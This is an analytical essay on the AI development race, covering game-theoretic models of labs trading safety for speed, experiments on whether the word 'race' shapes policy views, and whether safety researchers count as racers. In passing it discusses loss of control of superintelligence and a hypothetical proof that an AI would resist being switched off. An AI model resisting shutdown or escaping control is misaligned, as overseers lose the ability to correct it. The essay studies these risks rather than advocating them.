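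But the stronger team would then cut its own safety to get back in front. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team wins with a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1.

Here the stronger team leads by 0.5. With enmity at 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the stronger team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the weaker team could then match its score only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. The stronger team wins, as it would have if neither team had cut corners, but the chance of disaster is now 50%. With enmity at 0.5, the stronger team can take every precaution and still win. The weaker team could overtake it only by accepting a chance of disaster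 above 50%, and it would rather let its rival succeed, because that outcome is worth 0.5 to it.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by a result about information. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all choose the same safety level, *s*. Suppose there are *n* teams with enmity *e* and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and *μ*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again capped at 1.

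The paper's formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability. A team considering a cut in safety must then allow for all the cases in which it would have won anyway and the cut would only add danger. If everyone can see everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how much danger it must accept to stay ahead. Today's labs fall somewhere between the last two columns, because public leaderboards compare their released models but each lab can keep its best work private.

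Extra teams don't always add to the danger, though. When teams know only their own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams gamble. A weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Newer models give different results on the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. Gan summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This probably differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result because the teams in their model choose only once and can't make a deal. Firms trying to hold each other to a deal need to see whether the other is keeping it.

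Gan asks how much of the labs' speed comes from the prize. Each lab in the model would hurry somewhat even with no prize, because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, three racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes over 90% of this gap, but the share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal.

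These numbers depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. Gan then works out how strongly the contest must reward speed to make that worthwhile. The result measures how valuable the labs would have to think the prize is, so it is not evidence that the prize exists.

Leaks also weaken the reason to hurry in Gan's model. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real leaks take months, so a lab could be more than halfway through an 18-month takeoff before its discoveries reached the others. The White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 would not help in the model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast each lab can go.

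There is a little evidence on how people behave in such contests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, much as Armstrong and colleagues' weaker team does. But the researchers noticed this pattern while exploring their data and had not planned to test for it. Also, the risk in their game fell only on the player who took it, while a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model ruins everyone.

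### Wooden horses

A last group of critics accept that labs are running towards something but dispute that they would be glad to get there. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, has compared the labs to cities each hauling a large wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are hauling them in too.

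In her essay in Time, Grace argued that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself, in which case rushing could be the losing move even for a selfish lab. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that Bob would be less careful.

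The physicist Max Tegmark makes a stronger claim when he calls the competition a "suicide race". On this view, if nobody can control a superintelligence, everyone loses no matter who builds it. Arbel and Tokson describe building superintelligence before anyone can align it as "a race toward a brick wall", which leaves open that alignment might one day be possible.

Armstrong and colleagues' model helps show what Tegmark and Grace each have to assume. A team that wins with safety level *s* gets *s* on average. If it lets a rival with safety level *r* win, it gets *r* × (1 − *e*). For Tegmark both payoffs are zero, so there is nothing to race for, but he has to assume that no lab could align a superintelligence in the time a race allows. Grace has to assume much less, only that hurrying adds enough danger to push *s* below what the team would get by letting its rival win.

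A modest risk is not enough for that. Grace reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 researchers she surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects. Suppose a rival's AI would carry a 10% chance of disaster, and enmity is 0.5. Letting the rival win is then worth 0.45 to a selfish lab, so it does better by rushing unless its own chance of disaster is above 55%. For someone who doesn't mind which company succeeds, letting the rival win is worth 0.9, and rushing makes sense only if it is safer than the rival's work. Grace similarly argues that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers who want fame and fortune may care a great deal.

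A defender of racing will answer that the rival is more reckless than this. If the rival would build superintelligence with a 70% chance of disaster, letting it win is worth only 0.15 at the same level of enmity. A lab could then accept an 85% chance of causing disaster itself and do no worse than if it let the rival win. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials will reason like this and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems unacceptable. The arithmetic is valid, but it depends on the lab's own estimates of how careful it is and how careless everyone else is.

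Alexander thinks that many people who want to win the race are being inconsistent, because winning matters most in the same cases where alignment matters most. If AI is an ordinary technology, a country that comes second can copy the winner, so there is no need to hurry past safety problems. If AI goes from slightly superhuman to godlike overnight, coming first would matter, but nobody would have time to correct the system, and the winner would almost certainly lose control of it.

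The best reply is that there is a middle case, a takeoff lasting a year or two, in which a few months' lead might matter a great deal and the leader would still have time to test each system before building the next. Alexander himself says that if somebody did work out how to align AI, he would want them to get there before companies that didn't care, though he would prefer everyone to adopt the solution. Anyone who gives this reply has to believe that a hurried lab would succeed at alignment even though a careless one would fail.

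In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the second half of that belief. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a lab is safe as long as it could safely handle an AI more capable than any it has built. Safety research raises the level of capability the lab can handle safely, while capabilities research raises the level it has built. They argue that racing leaves less time at each level, so less safety research gets done before the next one arrives. Racing also makes it harder to hold back when safety falls behind. A defender of racing might answer that the most useful safety research needs the newest models, so time spent with weaker ones is worth less. How much less is an empirical question, and Gan simply assumes in the calibration that a month of safety research teaches as much at one level as at another.

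Some defenders say that a responsible lab should get ahead first and slow down later, when the danger is greatest. This only works if the lead is long enough to cover the slowdown, and the typical leading AI model has kept its place for about seven weeks. In Gan's model, a rule common to all labs slows the takeoff by 51 months. When a single lab slows to that pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

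## Does talking of a race change how people act?

The models in the previous section assume that labs already want to get ahead. Critics of the word "race" often argue that the word itself helps create this desire. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, makes this argument, warning that the image may come true because people believe it, even if it is inaccurate now. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, directs the project behind the collection.

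### What the image suggests

Critics object to at least six things that the image suggests, each of which makes some policies look sensible and others foolish.

Labs in a race are rivals. Harding, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, says that the only rule in such a contest is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". A lab that followed this rule would keep a good safety technique to itself. But if a rival's AI could cause a disaster that harms everyone, the lab might do better to share it.

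In a race, speed is the only merit that counts. Chatham House objects that the race image draws attention to scale and away from other things that may help a country use AI well, such as open and transparent institutions. Hegseth, the defence secretary, applied the image to weapons. In a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote, he said that going too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

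In a race, caution looks like weakness. Martha Lane Fox, an entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, complains in her essay that the AI industry treats safety as a hurdle. She contrasts it with aviation, where companies test every new tool rigorously and flying is statistically the safest way to travel. Chatham House says that a government in a hurry may ignore ethical principles, or value them only as a way of getting ahead.

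In a race, regulation looks like a handicap, the extra weight a racehorse has to carry. Senator Ted Cruz came close to this image when he said that America should outrace China and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Arbel and Tokson reply that governments normally weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits, as they do for medicines, chemicals and cars. A safety test that delays a product by three months might be well worth the delay, but someone who thinks of AI as a race may consider only the lost time.

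People who describe AI development as a race usually name only two contestants, the United States and China. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks this harms "middle powers" because it makes their own interest in AI look like a matter of choosing a side. James Lewis, who wrote the CEPA article against the term "arms race", objects that most of the competition is between dozens of private companies seeking profits.

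Finally, a race offers no honourable way to stop, because a runner who stops for any reason has lost. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to work on safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is China). The race image has no obvious place for an agreement to stop together. Arbel and Tokson go further and claim that safety agreements and slower development are inconceivable while the only question is who finishes first.

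People have used the Space Race to support opposite AI policies, so we can't work out the effects of the race image just by listing its connotations. Harding wants policymakers to keep the Space Race as their model because diplomacy brought rules to that rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, while both were still trying to get there. The White House cited the same contest as a reason to win the AI race.

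### Talk of a race and an actual race

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. Their concerns included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

Talk of a race can change how people act even when nobody is racing. Suppose two countries are each developing AI at a comfortable pace, and a newspaper persuades legislators in one of them that they are falling behind. If the legislators reject a safety law for that reason, the talk has made people less safe. Labs that never used the word would still have a reason to cut corners if being first brought a large enough prize.

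If talk of a race is causing the danger, officials and journalists can help reduce it by choosing other words. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested looking for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. But changing the words will do little if the incentives are to blame.

But talk could also create the incentives. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They explain this with the security dilemma from international relations. One country believes it is in a race, so it spends more on AI to protect itself. A second country can't be sure that the spending is defensive, so it spends more too. The first takes this as proof that it was right about the race, and the cycle continues, leaving both less secure.

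*Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the arms race narrative itself introduced significant new risks. Werner similarly argues that an us-versus-them story wins government support at home while giving China a reason to join the race.

The mechanism is plausible, but Arbel and Tokson overstate the metaphor's effect when they claim that it "manufactures" a security dilemma. A Hoover Institution paper on China's military AI describes a dilemma that already exists between the two countries and that mistrust and misperception make worse. Freedman, a historian of war, argues in the Cambridge collection that domestic pressures can lock states into such competitions as much as any real need does. Much of what alarms a rival would also do so if nobody spoke of a race, such as the United States cutting off China's supply of advanced chips in 2022.

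The record so far also suggests that talk of a race is not enough by itself to start one. American headlines have described an AI arms race since 2017, yet Chan testified to Congress that China's policymakers care more about other goals than about reaching AGI. The share of AI articles that described a competition peaked in 2015 in CSET's counts, years before ChatGPT set off the labs' current contest. Neither fact refutes the idea that such talk is self-fulfilling, since Chinese leaders may pay more attention to presidents than to newspapers, and may take years to respond.

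What politicians say is weak evidence too. Cruz may oppose regulation because he believes in the race, or he may oppose it for other reasons and cite the race as justification. Arbel and Tokson allow for something like the second possibility when they write that the race can give labs "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. To find out whether the wording itself changes anyone's mind, a researcher has to vary only the wording.

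### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

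In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was almost as large, at 71% to 54%. Very few people thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime figures. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 follow-up, found an effect even on readers who couldn't remember which metaphor they had seen.

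In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor influences people by shaping how they interpret what they read next. They found that the metaphor affected which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate when it came in the report's first sentence, but not when it came in the last. The words "beast" and "virus" also made no difference when people only gave a synonym for one of them before reading a report without either metaphor.

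If that is right, it matters that the White House put "race" in the title of its AI plan. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the basic effect in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version that called crime simply a "problem", and they tested the text with and without other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the claim that the city's "defense systems have weakened". None of the experiments found an effect of the metaphor.

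The first three experiments had about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect, so Steen and colleagues included 1,026 in the last. In that one, 53% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, against 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". Reading about crime made a much bigger difference than which word the report used. In the first American experiment, people put an average of 0.75 enforcement measures among their top two before reading the report and 1.15 afterwards, whichever version they had read.

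Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) responded in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* with two new experiments that found the effect again. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted, and that such studies need carefully controlled materials and current information about how people see each policy. This is a fair point about studies that use a fixed list of measures, because Steen and colleagues' list, taken from the 2013 study, counted neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach as enforcement, though many people might call them reform. Still, the effect disappears when researchers change the answer options, so it is not a reliable basis for predicting how a government will behave.

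The effect may also be different for AI, because Addison was an invented city that readers knew only from the report. A senator who hears about the AI race has already heard a great deal about AI and China, so one more use of the word "race" may do very little. But the senator may have heard the word many times, and no experiment with a single paragraph can measure the effect of that repetition.

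### War or race

One experiment did test the word "race", but about climate change. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had people read an article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply an issue. The sample was 3,000 Americans recruited online, according to The Conversation. Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Answers to the neutral version tended to fall in between.

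"Race" appears to have been the least rousing of the three descriptions, which counts against the idea that the word always makes people hurry. But the article described a race against climate change, which is closer to a race against time than to a contest between nations, and critics of "AI race" mostly object to the rivalry. The study also doesn't show the effect of combining a race with the threat of war, as "arms race" does.

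The effect of a metaphor also depends on the reader. Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* describes a later experiment in which war metaphors about climate change made both Democrats and Republicans more fearful, especially Republicans. But the Democrats were the ones who became more willing to act. A metaphor can evidently frighten people without moving them towards the policy the writer wanted.

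### What AI experiments have tested

The closest experiment on AI is by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 Americans. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts said an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles.

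- A nationalist article quoted a senior security official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- An article on the risks of an arms race quoted Elon Musk and warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Most of the articles made little difference, but the one quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI.

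This is some evidence, though not strong, that a warning about an arms race can reduce support for joining one. The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war and had no clear effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or perhaps one of the six comparisons (three articles and two questions) showed an effect by chance. The experiment also can't show what effect the phrase "arms race" has, because the control group read it too.

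After reading the phrase, however, Americans on average weakly agreed with both investing more and cooperating, which counts against the idea that the phrase makes people think only of winning. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale where −1 would mean that everyone treated them as opposites. Even among those who read the Musk article, the correlation was only −0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

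More recent studies have not tested the effect of the word "race" either. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of a technology, varying how advanced it was and which country owned it. Support averaged 3.5 for advanced technology from the United States but 2.6 for the same kind of technology from a competitor. This suggests that rivalry matters to people, but the study was a small pilot, and it varied the facts about the technology rather than the words used to describe the competition. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found that people use competing frames to argue over whether to slow AI down or speed it up,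 but they did not test whether the frames change anyone's opinion.

Polls show that much of the public agrees with those who want to win the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that American opinion broadly matches the White House's picture of a race for dominance. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But people could want their country to lead without having been told about a race.

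As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have given people the same article about AI with "race" in one version and a neutral word in another. The experiments on crime and climate are only suggestive for AI. Even a good experiment on the public would not show how the word affects the few hundred people who run labs and write policy, which is what most worries the critics. The closest thing to direct testimony is Andreessen's remark, mentioned earlier, that policymakers change their minds about regulation when he brings up China. He has an interest in believing this, and the policymakers may be responding to the thought of China rather than of a race.

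### In defence of the word

The simplest defence of the word "race" is that it may be accurate. If a lab shortens its safety testing because a competitor is about to release a model, calling this "innovation" rather than a "race" would hide the competitive pressure from the public. Even the Cambridge critics don't deny the competition. Harding accepts that nations will compete over AI, but objects to treating this as an arms race. Kono, the former Japanese foreign minister, argues from Japan's experience that middle powers can lose influence by being complacent about new technology, so a little more urgency might be useful for some countries.

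People can also call something a race to try to stop it. Lewis notes that "arms race" became a term of criticism during the Cold War, when opponents of the military-industrial complex used it to suggest mindless competition, wasted money and a growing danger to humanity. He thinks that people who declare an arms race today usually want to increase spending, attack whoever is in office, or reduce the risks. Safety campaigners belong to the last group and use the word as an accusation.

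Someone who calls AI development a race can't control what the audience concludes. In 2023 an open letter, whose signatories included Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called for a pause because labs were "locked in an out-of-control race". *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), a book review in the Journal of Democracy, reports that some senators and chief executives responded by urging the United States to "step up" its race against China. They may have accepted the letter's description but rejected its advice, or they may have wanted to go faster anyway, in which case a different word would not have helped.

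Many respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey saw no conflict between building more military AI and cooperating with China, so GovAI proposed testing messages that explain how the first makes the second less likely. Such messages might help campaigners, because someone who hears only that a race is dangerous can still hope to win it safely. Others try to show that the race is a choice. In October 2026 AI Frontiers published an excerpt from a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely under the title "The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable." Lovely keeps the phrase that Lewis would abandon, but argues that stopping is entirely possible and that business interests are the obstacle.

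## What would make a research group a participant?

OpenAI and DeepSeek are clearly competing to build AGI. It is less clear whether a safety research group that builds nothing is competing too, partly because people mean different things by taking part. Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about its strategy since 2004, refers to "the remaining and new race participants" in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), which implies that MIRI used to be one. Dai had in mind MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI, its name for a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. One reader doubted that this plan had sped anyone up much, and guessed that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had expected MIRI to fail and saw it as "a safety outfit". Both could be right, because Dai was judging MIRI by its aim and the reader was judging it by its effect.

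### Four tests

Most arguments about who is in the race rely on at least one of four tests. This sorting is only a convenience, since few people in the dispute state which test they use.

- Aim: a group takes part if it wants to reach AGI before anyone else does.
- Conduct: a group takes part if it builds AGI or tries to.
- Effect: a group takes part if its work moves a builder forward, whatever the group wants.
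- Response: a group takes part if it sets its pace by its rivals, and hurries when they do.

A lab like OpenAI appears to meet all four, so for labs it hardly matters which test people use.

People who model the race mathematically mostly define participants by what they do. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the racers are teams trying to be the first to build AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago, they are firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A group that spent everything on safety would have no realistic chance of reaching AGI first, so it would not be a racer in either model. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing by both conduct and aim, as speeding up one's own frontier development in order to build highly capable AI before competitors can.

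Aims can be hard to pin down. MIRI (2024) says that its goal throughout its history has been "to ensure that the long-term future goes well". It had that goal when it hoped to build a superintelligence and still has it now that it campaigns against building one. Aims can also be conditional. Another reader of Dai's post thought that no one should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai objected that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. The condition is also met whenever other people are racing, so someone with this aim would stay out only if no one else were racing.

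The response test is partly about what people fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that people trying to build AGI worry a lot that someone else will build it first, and can picture the newspaper headline announcing that success. Dreading that headline, rather than welcoming it, is one way of being in the race.

### Five people and some proofs

A hypothetical institute has five staff and no computer more powerful than a laptop. It publishes proofs about how a superintelligence would behave. One proof shows that, under certain assumptions, an AI with a particular type of goal would try to stop people from switching it off. Another describes a type of goal that would avoid this.

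The institute does not meet the aim test because its staff don't want to be first to AGI. They may hope that somebody builds a safe superintelligence, and they probably want to publish their theorems before other mathematicians do. But they would value a safe superintelligence equally whether OpenAI or Anthropic built it, so in Armstrong and colleagues' terms their enmity is zero. They would gain nothing by helping one lab cut corners to beat the other.

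The institute doesn't meet the conduct test either, at least on an ordinary understanding of building. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban on superintelligence complained that nobody had defined what counts as developing superintelligence, as distinct from developing AI in general. The institute's second proof is arguably a small piece of a design. But describing a type of goal is far from training a frontier model that has it, and the institute has no plans to train one.

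The effect test is much harder to apply, because the answer depends on what the labs do with the proofs. The earlier discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model used two teams with capabilities of 2.0 and 1.5 and enmity of 1. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 1.5 and leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

We can extend the original model by supposing that the institute's proofs halve the amount that safety takes off each team's score. The leader can then take every precaution and still score 1.5. The danger disappears, and if a higher score means finishing sooner, the leader finishes no sooner than before.

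With enmity at 0.5, however, the leader would already have been taking every precaution. Reducing how much those precautions slow the leader would then remove no danger, but would raise the leader's score from 1.0 to 1.5. The proofs that would make the other race safer would therefore only speed this one up.

A group that responds to the labs' pace is a participant only if it also treats the labs as rivals. Suppose a lab announces that AI will do all of its research within two years, and the institute drops a five-year project for one that it can finish in eighteen months. The labs now set the institute's pace, but that doesn't make them its competitors, just as a fire crew that drives faster because a fire is spreading isn't competing with the fire. One test is how the institute's staff would feel if a lab solved their problem first. They might be a little disappointed about the credit,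 but they would mostly be relieved, whereas OpenAI would not feel that way if Anthropic reached AGI first.

These answers depend on the details of the case. If the institute gave its proofs privately to one lab because it wanted that lab to win, it would share the lab's aim and be more like a member of its team. If it started training large models to try out its theorems, it would begin to meet the conduct test.

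### The surveyor

Suppose a surveyor goes ahead of the runners in a race to examine the finish line, finds that it lies at the edge of a cliff, and comes back to warn them. It would be odd to call her a runner, because she never meant to cross the line, would get no prize for crossing it, and would be glad if everyone stopped.

The same is true of a group that studies superintelligence to warn people about it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark calls the competition a "suicide race", and he had to think about where the race ends and what happens after that to reach this view. If such thinking were enough to put him in the race, nobody could give an informed reason for staying out.

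A very broad definition would also take in too many people. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. They knew a good deal about nuclear weapons, and their subject would not have existed without the arms race, but they had not joined it. The same goes for the diplomats who negotiated limits on the weapons. If "participant" covers everyone whose work is about the race, we need another word for the people who could end the race by stopping their work.

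The surveyor is a good comparison for the institute's first proof, which is a warning, but she fits less well with the second, which describes a type of goal that would avoid the problem. The second proof is more like finding a path down the cliff, and runners who know about a path have less reason to stop.

### The architect

The opposing argument starts from that second proof. An architect takes part in making a building even though she lays no bricks, because working out what the building must be like is part of making it. Similarly, because a safe AGI is still an AGI, someone who works out what it must be like has done some of the work of making an AGI.

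Physicists on the Manhattan Project worked out whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded that it would not. This safety research helped the project by removing a reason to stop. Unlike those physicists, the institute doesn't work for the builders, but a lab could use the institute's published proof in much the same way without hiring its author.

Some theorists hope that people will eventually build on their work. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of how AI agents learn and pursue goals, has said she hopes "we" will build a superintelligence based on one of her group's proposals, but only after much more theoretical work and extensive checks on its assumptions.

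This is a good argument that designing is a form of building, but a less convincing one that it is a form of racing. An architect who won't release her drawings until she has checked every beam, however long that takes, is contributing to a building but isn't trying to finish before a rival firm. Similarly, someone can help bring about AGI without caring who builds it first, or whether anyone builds it this century.

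The other half of the argument concerns what safety researchers assume. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes an impression from a twelve-week course on AI safety, that certain circles treat the arrival of AGI as "axiomatic". People discussed when it would come, how disruptive it would be and whether anyone could align it, but gave little attention to the possibility of not building it. People who assume that AGI is coming can easily conclude that a careful group had better build it first. On this view, a safety field that shares the assumption makes the race look more reasonable, even if nobody in the field joins it.

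In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Dai argues that early safety researchers said too little about the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause. He worries that people now starting work on other risks, such as the concentration of power, will make the same mistake. Their income, status and identity would come to depend on having solutions, which would make it harder to build agreement on a pause. This seems plausible, since few people like to hear that their life's work can't be finished in time.

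But this is a point about the culture of a field, and it doesn't follow from doing the research. A proof has the form "if an AI is like this, it will do that", and someone can accept it while being certain that nobody will build such an AI. Similarly, building codes describe what would happen to a tower in an earthquake, and a town can read them and decide not to build one. The institute could say in every paper that it thinks nobody should build a superintelligence, and the mathematics would stay the same.

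### Racing as fast as possible, but against nobody

In the same thread, Dai listed several harmful ideas that the field had inherited from Yudkowsky. One was that the field's main plan should be to "race to build a Friendly AI" before anyone built an unfriendly one. Dai says he has opposed this idea from the beginning. Kosoy replied that people absolutely do need to race to build a Friendly AI, that they should also try to ban the unfriendly kind, and that there is no contradiction in doing both.

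Another reader thought Kosoy was repeating a mistake OpenAI had made. OpenAI had set out to ensure that AGI would benefit all of humanity, but had drifted into wanting to build it itself. The reader argued that a friendly AI needing to come first doesn't mean that building it should be the main plan.

Kosoy answered that the two cases were not at all alike. She was racing to solve the alignment problem, whereas OpenAI's methods were, in her view, completely inadequate for solving it. She had also signed a public statement on superintelligence that OpenAI had not signed. By "racing" she meant reaching a solution "as fast as possible", not ahead of anyone else. "My race is cooperative, their race is adversarial," she wrote. The other reader accepted that Kosoy's research had not made OpenAI's mistake, and directed the complaint at MIRI's earlier years instead.

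Kosoy's distinction is real. If two alignment researchers are both working as fast as they can and one finds the answer, the other can stop work and celebrate. They have no reason to hide results from each other, except to keep the results from people who might misuse them. Two labs that would each lose customers to the other are in a very different position.

But it doesn't remove all rivalry. Kosoy wants a friendly AI to exist before an unfriendly one does, though she doesn't mind who builds it. She is therefore competing with anyone who would build a superintelligence without solving alignment, while cooperating with other alignment researchers. If she saw such a builder getting close, she would have the same reason to cut corners that any racer has. Her protection against this is her view that a superintelligence people merely hope is safe would not count as winning.

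A third reader had trouble imagining a speed race without competitors and suggested climbing as a healthier comparison. Even speed climbers can use an auto-belay, a device that catches them if they fall. Mount Everest needs different equipment from a local hill, and climbers have to slow down on it to avoid altitude sickness. Similarly, more capable systems may need new methods and a slower pace. But a climber who turns back can usually try again next year, so the comparison leaves out the reason for Kosoy's hurry, which is that alignment researchers may not have another year.

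### Two problems in a race

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake has described a race whose contestants are two engineering problems rather than people. The problems are how to build a superintelligent AI and how to build an aligned one. In her account, everyone dies if people solve superintelligence before alignment, and everyone gets a utopia if they solve alignment first.

Leake thinks that almost everything about the future depends on whether the first AI to get there is aligned, and comparatively little on who builds it. The head of OpenAI would not get a noticeably better utopia than anyone else if it is aligned, and would be just as dead if it isn't. Leake therefore sees people whose work brings the bad outcome closer as confused rather than villainous, and thinks most of them believe they are helping aligned AI come first.

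Safety researchers are by definition participants in this race, because they work on one of the two problems. The five people at the institute are participants too, if their proofs are any good. A lab's alignment team works on the same problem as they do, and an engineer at that lab might work on both problems in one day.

Taking part in Leake's race doesn't mean taking part in the contest between labs, though someone who says "we're in a race" about the two problems may seem to be admitting to that. A participant in Leake's race needn't even want the labs to go faster, since delaying one contestant in that race is as good as speeding up the other. A reader who agreed completely with Leake took the post as a reason to oppose all AGI development for at least fifty years.

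Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that people are closer to being able to build AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. On that view, alignment researchers are behind in a race they have to win, mainly against ordinary progress at the labs.

Leake's account leaves out problems that might remain after alignment is solved. Dai thinks several of these could take decades to work out, including how to treat AIs that may be conscious and how to protect people from AI-powered persuasion. Solving alignment first might therefore lead to something well short of utopia.

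More importantly for safety researchers, the contestants are not separate, as runners in an ordinary race usually are. An aligned superintelligence is a superintelligence, so anyone who fully solved the alignment problem, in Leake's sense, would also have solved the problem of building one. A theorem about how an AI should plan under uncertainty might bring both solutions closer.

### Tegmark's two camps

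In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), Tegmark proposed a simpler division, based on what people want to happen. He says people who identify with AI safety have split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, for reasons such as capitalism or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B says "don't race to superintelligence", because its members think it would be uncontrollable or would lead to tyranny or extinction.

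Tegmark was promoting the statement that Kosoy had signed, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people could build it safely and the public wanted it. He thought it separated the camps much better than a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction had. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the earlier statement, but when Tegmark invited the heads of every American frontier company to sign the new one, none did. He admitted that employment was an imperfect guide to which camp someone was in, since someone at one of the top companies had told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

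Tegmark says that Camp A also tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for new medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

The five-person institute could belong to either camp, because Tegmark's question is whether anyone should race, not whether to study alignment. Its staff could sign the statement and keep working on their proofs. Putting all alignment researchers in Camp A confuses the two questions.

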